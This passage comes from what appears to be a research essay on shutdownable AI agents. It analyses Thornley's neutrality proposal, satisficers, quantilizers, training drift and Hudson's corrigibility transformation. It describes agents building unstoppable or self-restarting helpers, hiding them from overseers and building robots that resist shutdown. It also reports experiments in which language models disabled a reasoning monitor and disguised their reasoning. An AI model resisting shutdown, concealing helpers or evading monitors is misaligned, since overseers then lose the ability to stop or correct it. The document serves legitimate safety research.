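Neutrality requires a zero probability of paying, and the trained Qwen would still pay in about three cases in ten if someone sampled its answers at random. But training moved both models in the predicted direction, and most of the way by the second measure. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, where the prompts described influencing a human overseer, training cut the rate from 91% to 47%.

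The tasks consist of collecting coins and answering multiple-choice questions about documents and shutdown times, and none involves building a helper. One control experiment comes close, using 200 prompts in which influencing shutdown improved the score whether shutdown came early or late. The trained Qwen favoured influencing it. When influencing shutdown did not affect the score, the model was close to indifferent, and when it lowered the score, the model weakly preferred not to. In each case the model's preference followed the effect on the score, as the theory predicts, even when that meant favouring interference.

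### When the stop routine is the expensive option

Disabling an agent's own shutdown button takes extra work because the button already exists, whereas with a new delegate the extra work is building a button. If the agent in the construction case cares only about the building, the unstoppable software is better whether the agent's own shutdown comes early or late, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it.

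Measures that make resisting less attractive also work less well when the agent is building helpers. A faint dislike of resisting its own shutdown is enough for a neutral agent, because it expects no gain from resisting. But it can gain by leaving out a helper's stop routine. If it dislikes building unstoppable software by half a unit, and omitting the stop routine saves a whole unit, it will omit the routine. The aversion has to be as large as the largest saving the agent will ever meet, at which point it amounts to a positive preference for stoppable helpers.

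Overseers also can't deter the agent by threatening to shut it down. Thornley concedes that neutral agents are reckless in this respect. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. The agent steals because stealing yields more in both cases: $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down early, and $102 rather than $101 if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and repeat until the bad effects are gone. That is a fair answer when the damage ends with the agent. But a helper that nobody can stop keeps running while the agent that built it is shut down and retrained, so the overseers may not get a second attempt.

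His remedy for the factory on top of the button is more useful here. If the overseers control the site's electricity, or the accounts through which a software helper works, they can stop the helper without relying on the parent's choices. But the safety then comes from the overseers' control of the surroundings, and the parent's neutrality only means that it won't spend resources to take that control away.

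### Copies, training and concealment

In a forum exchange about the proposal, Thornley conceded that ensuring that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents "is hard". He also granted that POST alone doesn't guarantee this, since a POST agent would launch subagents if doing so looked good enough given each possible length. He gives three arguments that the danger is still limited, each offering a reason to expect that the easiest way to get help will also be safe, or at least visible.

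As Thornley notes, making an exact copy of an artificial agent is as easy as copying and pasting a long list of parameters, and an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. A parent that wants an assistant with the same capabilities and goals can therefore copy itself, and nobody needs to write a stop routine if the copy will shut down on the same signal. This is a good reason to expect c, the task value lost by choosing the stoppable delegate, to be negative in an important class of cases.

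However, copying the parameters doesn't copy the channel that carries the shutdown signal. A copy running on a rented server may be willing to stop but never receive the order. Neither theparent nor the copy has a reason to pay for the connection, because both are neutral about how long the copy runs. Many helpers also won't be copies. A small control program is enough to run a crane, and a cheaper model is often good enough for routine parts of a task. The argument covers helpers that resemble their parent, so it doesn't apply to the crane's control program.

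The argument from training concerns capable helpers that are not neutral. To make one out of itself, the parent would have to change the parameters to remove neutrality while keeping the capabilities. Thornley thinks this would probably take a training process, and the parent would then face its own alignment problem, because the new agent might not do what the parent wants. He adds that overseers could watch for and train against the creation of such agents much more easily than they could guard against every possible form of resistance.

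The alignment problem gives a cautious parent a real reason to favour copies. But a parent can avoid the training by using a model that somebody else has trained. Any model without special training for neutrality may serve, since the untrained Qwen in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* almost always chose the longer life. If the task is narrow and the parent can check the results, the risk that the helper has other goals may matter little. The experiments also suggest that neutrality might be easy to remove, because it was easy to install. One pass over 2,048 prompts made an eight-billion-parameter model close to neutral in its choice of length without making it worse at choosing the better result. However, answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about far more capable agents.

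Thornley's point about monitoring is stronger when agents rarely launch helpers. Overseers can look for training runs if an agent must set one up to get a non-neutral helper. But if the agent can call a ready-made model hundreds of times a day, overseers have to check whether each helper is neutral. Training the agent not to produce non-neutral agents could work, but it would give the agent its own reason to avoid them, so the design would no longer rely on neutrality alone.

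The argument from concealment applies when overseers would shut the agent down on discovering its helper. Hiding the helper would then gain the agent only a longer life, and a neutral agent won't give up anything for that. It therefore builds the helper openly, and the overseers can step in. For helpers that people would recognize as dangerous, this is the most persuasive of the three arguments, because it follows directly from Neutrality and needs no assumption about how anyone makes new agents.

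Whether the parent has reason to hide a helper depends on how overseers would respond to finding it. Suppose they would cut off the helper's access and leave the parent running. Discovery would then lower what the parent achieves however long it runs, so the parent would have reason to put resources into hiding the helper. If the helper's work is worth 10 units and the chance of discovery is one in two, the parent would give up as many as 5 units to keep it secret. Thornley answered a similar objection on the forum, about an agent that builds a killer drone, by saying that people who noticed would probably just shut down the agent. That seems right for a drone, but if a useful agent had one badly made subagent among fifty, overseers might well remove only the subagent. Even when an agent hides nothing, a reviewer still has to notice what it did, such as leaving a stop routine out of the crane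 software.

### Where the agent's life ends

Relative cost may not be the main issue, depending on whether the agent has preferences about what happens after its own shutdown. In Thornley's notation, a life is a list of what the agent achieves at each timestep, and the list ends with the entry "shutdown". On a strict reading, nothing that happens afterwards counts, so the agent neither gains if a helper keeps working nor loses if the helper does damage.

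The definition of a trajectory does not force this reading. A trajectory includes the states the agent passes through, and a running helper is part of the last one. POST allows almost any ranking of trajectories of equal length, so an agent that wants more paperclips in the world may prefer one that leaves a paperclip machine running after it. The following consequence is an inference from the definitions, not one of Thornley's results. Suppose the overseers switch off every stoppable helper when they switch off the parent, and an unstoppable helper would go on to make ten more paperclips. The unstoppable helper is then ten paperclips better at every trajectory length, so Neutrality requires the parent to choose it even if making it unstoppable takes nine paperclips' worth of effort. The parent would give up paperclips to avoid having a stoppable helper, although it is neutral about its own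 shutdown and would give up none to delay it.

Thornley requires the agent's preferences to make resisting shutdown costly in almost all situations. He believes that in practice this rules out only agents that value acts of resistance for their own sake, which would not include the agent in this example, since it values paperclips.

A helper can also stop while its parent keeps running. Thornley defines shutdown as the agent itself receiving a specific signal. This definition is useful because it lets a neutral robot protect itself in traffic. In his example, a trash-collecting robot knows that its shutdown will come at timestep 5 whatever it does. If it crosses the road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 units or, if a car hits it, none, for an average of 2. If it waits a timestep for the road to clear, it earns 3 for certain. The robot therefore waits, and Neutrality permits this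 because shutdown comes at the same timestep either way.

The same arithmetic applies when the risk is that an overseer will stop a helper. A stoppable helper with an even chance of being recalled at the start is worth 2, while an unstoppable one that takes a timestep longer to build is worth 3. The neutral parent builds the unstoppable one because only the parent's own signal counts as shutdown, so it treats an overseer's recall of the helper as a hazard to avoid, like a passing car.

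Designers could define shutdown more broadly, so that a trajectory ends only when the parent and all its delegates have stopped. Carey and Everitt's variable S works this way. A parent that was neutral about that event would not spend resources to keep its helpers running longer. But it would still choose a helper that can't be shut down whenever that helper required fewer resources than one that can.

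Preferences about what happens after shutdown can also favour the stop routine. Suppose the agent dislikes leaving machinery in motion, so it values an early shutdown at −50 if it leaves runaway cranes and at 0 if the cranes are halted. Under Neutrality+, with equal scales, the agent then makes the same calculation as a causally indifferent one, so it writes the stop routine and would give up almost 50 units to do so. Thornley counts this kind of planning for early shutdown as an advantage over Armstrong's corrections, which make the agent act as if it were certain to stay on. But here the protection comes from the agent's dislike of runaway cranes, which the paperclip agent lacks, and the proposal is meant as a safeguard for agents whose preferences have turned out wrong.

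### A robot built to resist on the agent's behalf

Thornley describes a case in which a neutral agent strictly prefers to build a helper that resists shutdown. A money-making agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps and is waiting for a coin toss. On one result, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. On the other, it will probably shut down early, but if it survives it will earn another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will fight off the early shutdown if the second result comes up. (Thornley's prose ties the robot to the wrong side of the coin, but his lotteries are clear.)

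| Outcome | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late shutdown, no extra money | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early shutdown | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Late shutdown, extra $3 | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If shutdown comes early, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, the agent expects $2.50 without the robot, because one in six late shutdowns brings $5 and the rest bring $2. With the robot, four in nine late shutdowns bring $5, and the expectation rises to about $3.33. Building the robot makes no difference given an early shutdown and is better given a late one, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The 2015 agent that built an arm to press its own button after bad luck made the same mistake in reverse. Soares and colleagues called this managing the news, because the agent improves its average for a given shutdown time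 by changing which cases fall under it.

Thornley accepts the result but doubts it will matter much in practice. The agent has to commit itself in advance, because once the coin has landed it faces an ordinary choice about its own shutdown, and any cost of resisting is enough to make it comply. Building the robot beforehand also takes resources. If the robot costs $1 at the first timestep, building it lowers the agent's expected payoff from $2 to $1 given an early shutdown, and from $2.50 to about $2.33 given a late one, so the agent doesn't build it.

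The price in that example is high relative to the prize. Under Neutrality+ with equal scales, building the robot adds about 83 cents to the total and subtracts its price once for each of the two lengths, so the agent would build it at any price below about 42 cents. An agent that simply maximized expected earnings would pay up to 90 cents. Neutrality+ therefore roughly halves the incentive in this case but doesn't remove it. The limit also grows with the stakes, so if the prize were $300, the neutral agent would pay up to about $42.

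How often an agent can commit itself this easily depends on what it can delegate. Thornley notes that the agent must be able to bind itself or another agent under its control. Software that routinely launches subagents may be able to bind one with a single line of instructions.

He also replies that a neutral agent will choose the cheapest method, which is likely to be an open one. If building the robot secretly carries a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, and building it openly carries a 99% chance but saves 50 cents, the agent will build it openly because it ignores the difference in risk. This protects the overseers if they notice in time and can stop both the robot and its builder.

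Thornley expects the agent to make a fairly harmless commitment if the easiest method happens to be secret. The agent can best raise its average at the later lengths by arranging to shut itself down at once on all but the very best news. A robot that resists when the best news comes would then add little, and a small loss would outweigh that gain. Even if the agent built the robot anyway, it would act only when the best possible news arrived.

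## When frequency or training habit breaks the tie

A neutral agent still takes the better of two options, so a difference of one unit in value can determine whether it writes a stop routine. An agent that settles for a good-enough plan is less sensitive to such differences. Suppose the agent in the construction case accepts any plan worth at least 90. The unstoppable software, at 100, and the stoppable software, at 99, both pass, so the choice between them depends on something else, such as how common each kind of plan is or a habit the agent picked up in training.

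### Agents that accept any plan above a threshold

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. This design is appealing because the agent can stop once it has done enough. If the threshold is an expected nine paperclips, the agent can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten, and it has no reason to turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

With a threshold of 90, the agent would accept stoppable software worth 99 or 91. It would just as readily accept unstoppable software worth 91, even if a stoppable version worth 99 were available. The agent tolerates a loss of task value, but not for the sake of a stop routine. If its designers raise the threshold to 99.5, only the unstoppable software passes. None of this depends on v_S, the value of the outcome if someone presses the button.

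The threshold also has to apply to expected utility. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes a utility function that levels off, where finishing the building is worth 1, not finishing it is worth 0, and a second building adds nothing. If there is a one in ten chance of a stop order that would end the project, stoppable machinery finishes the building with probability 0.9 and unstoppable machinery with probability 1, so the agent chooses the unstoppable machinery. A satisficer with an expected utility threshold of 0.85 would accept either.

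Stuart Armstrong, who devised utility indifference, doubted that satisficers would stay modest. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, starts from an inequality:

E[U, if some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if some agent satisfices U].

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. A maximizer's expected utility is therefore at least as high as a satisficer's, unless other agents penalize maximizers as such. If a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its threshold, it could carry out the strategy itself or turn itself into a maximizer. If it can easily rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer is simpler and also reaches the threshold. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-programmed rules against becoming maximizers, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to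 be dangerous as maximizers.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can turn them down to get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which falls short. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target. Other commenters pointed out that Sally could get the same result without changing her code by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. But then she would behave like a maximizer, at least in this case.

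The title of Armstrong's post overstates his argument. When remaining a satisficer also reaches the threshold, the agent has no reason to prefer either course. One commenter said that a satisficer facing two acceptable options is indifferent and needs some sort of tie-breaker. Another said that a maximizer rarely faces an exact tie in the real world, while a satisficer faces ties all the time, and thought a safe satisficer might be possible if someone found a good enough rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

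The obvious tie-breaking rules don't favour stop routines. If an agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order of its search. If it tries short programs first, it will often find a program without a stop routine before the same program with one. A rule that favours the quickest way to reach the threshold makes the agent a maximizer of speed, as people pointed out in the discussion under the post, so time spent on a stop routine counts against the stoppable version. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all later times works no better. A commenter predicts that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it had reached the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall if it receives no new information. Blinding itself would also prevent the agent from hearing its overseers.

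Armstrong's argument applies to delegates with little change. An agent that can't edit its own code may still be able to write another agent. One commenter thought the main danger was that building a maximizing "minion" to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to satisfice. The satisficer then reaches its threshold and stops, but the minion may carry on unsupervised. The coffee argument applies fully to the minion, since a maximizer of U_N has reason to resist shutdown even if its parent would have accepted it. A ban on building maximizers, described in the discussion as very tricky to program, would also fail to cover the crane software, which has no stop routine but doesn't maximize anything.

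### Drawing from the top of a base distribution

Jessica Taylor, who also proposed causal indifference, designed an agent with an explicit rule for choosing among good plans. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes her framework as tolerant of errors of omission in the utility function. For instance, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because nobody had included crashes in its utility function.

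Taylor's agent, the *quantilizer*, needs a *base distribution* D, which gives every available plan a probability. D might describe how often human engineers would choose each plan. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under D reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of what the engineers would have done. With q = 1, it imitates them. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best plan that has a nonzero probability under D.

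Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q under D, so their probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1:

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

If a plan straddles the cutoff, the agent counts only the part of its probability that fits. In every case, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Adding this up over all the plans of some kind K gives

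Q(K) ≤ D(K)/q.

No kind of plan can become more than 1/q times as frequent as it was in the base distribution.

Suppose the set K of plans that build unstoppable helpers makes up 1% of the base distribution D. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses a plan from K at most 10% of the time. The exact probability is Q(K) = r · D(K)/q, where r is the proportion of K, weighted by D, that falls in the top tenth.

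| Proportion of unstoppable plans in the top tenth (r) | How often the quantilizer builds an unstoppable helper |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the second row, whether a helper can be stopped is unrelated to its performance, so the agent builds unstoppable helpers exactly as often as the engineers do. It builds them more often when helpers without a stop routine tend to score higher.

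One unit of task value may make very little difference to a quantilizer. Suppose the engineers' plans for the building site range evenly in value from 0 to 100, because some engineers schedule the work much better than others, and leaving out the stop routine adds one unit to any plan. About 11% of the unstoppable plans, instead of 10%, then reach the top tenth, so the quantilizer builds unstoppable machinery about 1.1% of the time. An indifferent maximizer choosing between the best plan with the stop routine and the same plan without it would leave the routine out every time.

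The quantilizer does worse if the plans are otherwise alike. If every stoppable plan is worth 99 and every unstoppable one 100, all the unstoppable plans rank at the top, and the agent chooses one 10% of the time. If unstoppable plans made up 20% of the base distribution, they would fill the whole top tenth, and the agent would choose only unstoppable plans. The bound guarantees nothing when the share of unstoppable plans in D is q or more. Designers who want better performance have to lower q, and at q = 0.01 even a 1% share is too large.

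The quantilizer chooses at random among good plans instead of taking the best one, so it gives up task value, often a lot of it. It does not give up that value in order to get a stop routine. If the best stoppable plan falls just below the cutoff and an unstoppable one just above it, the agent will never choose the stoppable plan.

In return, designers get protection against harms they haven't thought of. If the average plan in D does k units of hidden harm, and no plan does less than zero, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q. Suppose each unstoppable plan does 50 units of harm when a stop order comes, and an order comes one time in ten. Each such plan then does 5 units of expected harm, and the average over D is 0.05. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm can't exceed 0.5, even if nobody has told the agent what a stop routine is. Quantilizing also achieves the highest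 expected utility of any selection method that never makes a plan more than 1/q times as frequent as it is in D, because it gives the best plans all the extra frequency the limit permits.

The bound covers only what the agent draws. Suppose the agent draws each of three successive steps from the top tenth of the options for that step, instead of drawing a whole construction plan. A sequence of steps can then become up to 1,000 times as frequent as it was among the engineers, so a plan that one engineer in a thousand would follow may become the usual one. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the agent then needs a base distribution over long and detailed plans, which is much harder to specify.

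### Why a quantilizer is less likely to build a maximizer

The bound also limits how often a quantilizer builds or becomes a stronger agent. If one base plan in a million writes a maximizer and hands it the task, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000 draws, however well the maximizer would perform. A satisficer has no such limit. It may build another satisficer, but a maximizer would also pass its test, so it may stop being mild the first time it delegates. A quantilizer's mildness is more durable because handing everything to a powerful optimizer is unusual, and the bound limits how much more common a quantilizer can make it.

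A quantilizer's tendency to avoid delegating to strong automated agents depends on such delegation being unusual. If engineers routinely give these agents difficult parts of their work, the base distribution contains many plans that do the same, and the plans that delegate the most may well score highest. The quantilizer would then delegate heavily while staying within its bound. Whether those agents can be stopped depends on how the engineers set them up.

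More generally, a base distribution is hard to choose because it has to be safe enough that a random plan would do little harm and good enough that the top fraction includes plans that solve the task. For heavy machinery, the practice of experienced engineers may meet both requirements. For software helpers, even an accurate record of past practice can be misleading about stoppability. A programmer who runs a short script at her desk may write no stop routine because she can end the program herself. If an agent copies her script and runs it overnight on a distant server, the script still has no stop routine, and the programmer is no longer there to end it.

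### What training leaves behind

A trained policy, such as a language model that works as a programming agent, usually contains no explicit base distribution or cutoff. When two programs would both satisfy the user, its choice depends on habits it learned in training. A model trained to predict human-written text and code tends to write what people wrote in similar circumstances. In this respect it resembles a quantilizer with q = 1. If 30% of comparable human programs include a working stop command, a perfect imitator would include one about 30% of the time, whether the command took a minute or an hour to write.

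Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its actions earn, can turn an exact tie between actions into a fixed habit. It is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the agent can always tell what state it is in and each action in each state earns a numerical reward. Thornley points out that such a process always has a best policy with no randomness. An agent trained to optimality may therefore always pick the same action in a given state, even if another would earn just as much. If stoppable and unstoppable helpers earn identical rewards, the agent might always write one kind, and chance events early in training could determine which.

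Randomness can also survive training. In Thornley's account, many reinforcement learning agents start by choosing at random, and a coffee-fetching robot may keep choosing at random between two identical cups because the user is happy with either one and training therefore doesn't remove the randomness. He proposes training agents to choose at random, but only between options that would keep them running for different lengths of time.

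Thornley also uses a rule called Maximality for choices among more than two options. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among those that remain, but the rule doesn't specify the probabilities. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between stoppable and unstoppable helpers, and the remaining options are one stoppable design and nine unstoppable ones. If it gives each design the same chance, it will write an unstoppable helper nine times in ten, just because the list included more of them.

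Some theorists assume instead that an agent with no preference keeps to the status quo. If its employer's template already includes a stop command, such an agent would leave the command in place. Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. An agent asked to write a new helper from scratch may well face such a set.

A bias towards simple policies could also settle the choice. Thornley expects simple conditions to be easier to instil through training than complex ones, and he argues that an aversion to resisting shutdown is complex because it depends on human preferences. For instance, an agent that stays on by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, but one that stays on by satisfying its user isn't. A disposition to build shutdownable helpers is complex for the same reason, since the agent has to know who has authority and what counts as getting in their way.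 "Write whatever completes the task" is simpler. However, a simple policy doesn't always produce short programs. "Start from the standard template" is also simple, and if the template includes a stop command, the same bias would help to preserve it.

A model that always starts from the template may write the extra lines out of habit, even when the task would go slightly faster without them. Its behaviour then looks like that of an agent with a positive preference, because it gives up some task value for a stoppable helper. But the amount it gives up is an accident of training, and the habit may disappear where no template exists.

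### Human practice as a default

Copying human practice may be a tolerable default for many helpers. On Unix-like operating systems, an ordinary program ends when it receives the standard termination signal, unless the programmer adds code to handle the signal differently. A model that writes an ordinary script therefore usually produces something that a person with access to the machine can stop. Engineers also routinely fit emergency stops to heavy machinery. A model that imitates human practice would inherit these conventions without needing any view about why they matter.

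The conventions are less helpful for programs that have to run for a long time. Engineers want a web service to keep working after a crash, so they often run it under a supervisor program that restarts it whenever it ends. If an agent sets up its helper the same way, a new copy starts moments after an overseer ends the helper's process. To shut the helper down, the overseer has to know about the supervisor and stop it. Engineers didn't adopt this setup to escape oversight, and most reviewers would see the helper's design as good practice. A helper that restarts also finishes more of its tasks, so a quantilizer would tend to rank plans that include one near the top.

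Biyani and colleagues tested a language model's own obedience, but how often a model builds stoppable helpers without being asked should be measured separately. A direct test would ask the model for a long-running helper without mentioning shutdown, start the helper, and send it a stop order halfway through a task. Searching the code for a function called "stop" would be easier but less informative, since the function may not work, or a supervisor process may restart the helper. The test should also cover different kinds of helper, because a model could write scripts that stop normally but set up overnight services to restart themselves.

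### How further training can move the default

A good result on such a test would apply only to the model as tested. Developers usually keep training a model for performance, and this can change how often it writes stop routines, even if nobody has considered that effect.

A mild way to improve performance is to have the model write n programs and keep the highest-scoring one. A program of a given kind can be kept only if it appears among the n attempts, and the chance of that is at most n times its original frequency. This gives a bound like the quantilizer's, with n in place of 1/q. If 1% of the model's programs are unstoppable and those always score higher, the best of ten will be unstoppable about 9.6% of the time.

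Reinforcement learning can go much further. Developers often reward a model for its score and penalize it for moving away from its starting behaviour. If τ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy under a common form of this rule multiplies the starting probability of each program by e^(U/τ), where U is its score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A program that scores one unit more than another therefore gains on it by a factor of e^(1/τ). Suppose the model writes unstoppable crane software 1% of the time at the start, and the programs differ only in the one unit that the stop routine takes away:

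| Weight of the penalty (τ) | Share of unstoppable software under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

When the penalty is halved from 0.2 to 0.1, the model goes from writing unstoppable software slightly more than half the time to writing it almost every time. This can happen even if the developers lowered the penalty for an unrelated reason, such as getting better schedules for the cranes, and even if the model has no preference about shutdown.

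The shift occurs only if the difference affects the training score. If the score doesn't depend on programming time or code length, and the stop routine doesn't slow the cranes down, the two versions receive the same reward and this rule doesn't change their relative frequency. Imitation then still determines which version the model builds more often. But many training scores reward finishing more tasks in less time, and few tasks require the helper to stop halfway. A stop routine that never runs during training can only lower the model's reward, while a supervisor that restarts a crashed helper raises it. Developers could reverse the pressure by sending stop orders during training and scoring the response, though they would then be deliberately rewarding stoppable helpers.

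The base distribution can also change if developers train a new model on programs that an earlier model wrote. Suppose one round of quantilizing with q = 0.1 starts from human programs, and a second round starts from the first round's output. Each round can make a kind of program at most 10 times as frequent, but together they can make it up to 100 times as frequent as it was among human programmers. A kind of helper that people built 1% of the time could then become the only kind the model builds.

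## Designs that reward or require stoppable helpers directly

Developers who send stop orders during training and score the response are deliberately adding a preference to the objective. The simplest version is a penalty. If the agent in the construction case loses 10 units for leaving out the stop routine, it ends up with 90 units without the routine and 99 with it, so it writes the routine. It would write any routine that used up less than 10 units.

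A penalty for omitting a shutdown routine doesn't change the agent's other motives. If a stop order would still lower its score, the agent has reason to write the routine to avoid the penalty and then prevent anyone from using it. Rubi Hudson proposes removing that motive before adding a penalty. Aran Nayebi proposes ranking several safety values above the task.

### A free way to refuse

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn almost any goal into one the agent has no reason to protect from its overseers. An *update* is any change to the agent's goal that overseers send through an agreed channel, and shutdown counts as one.

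In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. It has to step on a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Left to its original goal, the agent walks straight across and ignores any request. If designers forbid it to ignore requests, it goes to the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it walks back over the tile until a request comes. Hudson wants it to walk straight across and stop if asked, and gets there in four steps:

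1. *Make the agent myopic.* Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the agent expects, under its original goal, from taking action a in situation s. The new agent receives this whole estimate as soon as it chooses a, and gives no weight to later rewards. It still chooses the same actions, including a trip to the button, because the estimate already covers the future.
2. *Let it refuse for free.* Every action now comes in two versions. With a₀ the agent refuses any update that arrives, and with a₁ it accepts. Refusing takes no time or resources, so the trip to the button no longer gains anything.
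3. *Score both versions as if the agent refused.* The reward is Q(s, a₀) whichever version the agent picks, which leaves it indifferent between refusing and accepting.
4. *Break the tie.* The agent receives a small bonus δ for choosing a₁.

Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour takes away 1, and a request comes half the time:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
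| Walk straight, accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Button first, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

For any positive δ, the agent's best choice is to walk straight and accept. Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't lower performance before the first request arrives, as long as an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. The agent also has no reason to resist an order that cuts off an action halfway, since it has already collected its reward.

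Like the 2015 correction term, the recipe scores the agent as if the overseers' order had changed nothing, so neither gives any weight to how well a shutdown goes. In a footnote, Hudson concedes that the method does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so uses no resources, and advises overseers to ensure that disrupting their update channels uses at least a few. An action that blocks updates and also saves resources, such as leaving out a helper's stop routine, is worse, because the transformed agent will always choose it.

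### Extending the refusal to helpers

Hudson therefore treats helpers separately. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too. Under the extended recipe, the agent can refuse updates for every agent descended from it, not just for itself. It also incurs a penalty for any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values that Q can take.

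The construction case shows what each change does. Suppose again that overseers have a one-in-ten chance of stopping the machinery, which would leave 60 units of work undone, and that Q runs from 0 to 100:

| Machine software | Agent can refuse only for itself | Agent can also refuse for the machinery | With a penalty of 101 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Stoppable | 93 | 99 | 99 |

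Without the extended refusal, which scores the machinery as if it could refuse a stop order, the stop routine lowers the agent's score by 7 units: 1 for writing it and 6 for the risk that someone uses it. The penalty for leaving the routine out would still make the agent write it. But the agent would then give up as many as 6 units to keep a stop order from reaching the machinery, or do the job without helpers if it could earn 95 that way. The extended refusal removes the 6-unit loss and, with it, the agent's reason to interfere.

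The drawback of this arrangement is that the agent needs a working veto over stop orders to everything it has built, and only the bonus δ keeps it from using the veto. The bonus remains reliable when the agent misestimates Q, because refusing and accepting share a single estimate. An error affects both equally and leaves the difference of δ intact.

The penalty gives the agent a positive preference for stoppable helpers that outweighs anything at stake in the task. An agent with these scores would rather build nothing and score 0 than build unstoppable cranes and score −1. A penalty of 2 would have been enough in the construction example. Hudson needs the larger one because the proof has to rule out every forbidden action in every situation, but a penalty that large raises the old worry that the agent will sacrifice too much to keep its helpers stoppable.

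### What the guarantee takes for granted

Theorem 3.6 in *Corrigibility Transformation* applies to any goal whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent itself has. The extended recipe turns such a goal into a recursively corrigible one, and the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update.

"As well as before" has a narrow meaning here, because the theorem compares the finished agent with one that already has the penalty but not the rest of the recipe. Both agents avoid unstoppable helpers, so the comparison leaves out whatever they lose by doing so. Suppose the best available helper is a ready-made model that ignores stop orders and is worth 70 units, and the best stoppable helper is worth 40. Both agents use the stoppable one and get 40 units, so the comparison shows no loss, but a user who would otherwise have had the first helper is 30 units worse off. The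 abstract's description of corrigibility "without sacrificing performance" is fair for the agent's own shutdown but not for its choice of helpers.

The theorem also assumes that the designers know which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible. The proof that the agent never takes these actions is short, because the penalty is larger than any possible gain, but listing the actions is hard. Hudson leaves a full definition of agent-creating actions to others, and suggests that for now designers could count actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That rule would catch a parent that trains its own successor, but it would miss a call to a model that somebody else has trained, a supervisor program that restarts a helper after an overseer has ended it, and the crane software, which involves no training.

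Even a careful list requires decisions about borderline cases. A crane program has no goal in the paper's sense, so it is unclear whether it could fail to be corrigible. A training run meant to produce a corrigible helper may have a small chance of producing something else. If the list includes such runs, the agent can hardly train anything, and if it leaves them out, the guarantee no longer covers what they produce.

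### Experiments on the agent's own shutdown

Hudson tested the basic recipe in two grid worlds and on language models. None of these experiments included the recursive extension or let an agent build a helper.

The first grid world resembles the example above, with a tile that requests shutdown 90% of the time. Hudson trained 64 agents by each of five methods. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of test runs in one layout and 92% in another, about as often as it was requested. No other method reached 10%. Agents that had no option to refuse often went to the button that disables the tile, in 62.5% of runs in the first layout and 79.7% in the second. If designers simply force helpers to obey, a parent that still loses when they obey would probably do something similar.

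In the second grid world, agents earned rewards for picking fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, and where fruit was plentiful they picked 0.33 pieces of it per run, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. When fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted about 98% of updates, and agents given a large reward for accepting did almost as well, at 96%. When fruit was scarce, agents with the transformed goal accepted 95%, but those given the large reward accepted only 74%.

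For the language models, Hudson used 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. He told the models to cheat, and warned them that their code would not run if a monitor reading their reasoning detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%.

This fall is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions would produce the same result whatever its motives. The fall in attempts to disguise reasoning, from 17.3% to 0.1%, is more informative because the new goal did not explicitly forbid disguising reasoning.

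Another comparison fits the theory less well. A model that can disable the monitor without losing anything should have no reason to disguise its reasoning too, yet models with that option disguised their reasoning about as often as models without it (17.3% against 16.2%). This may be because a model loses almost nothing by disguising a few lines of reasoning, in which case the footnote's exception applies.

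### Safety values that outrank the task

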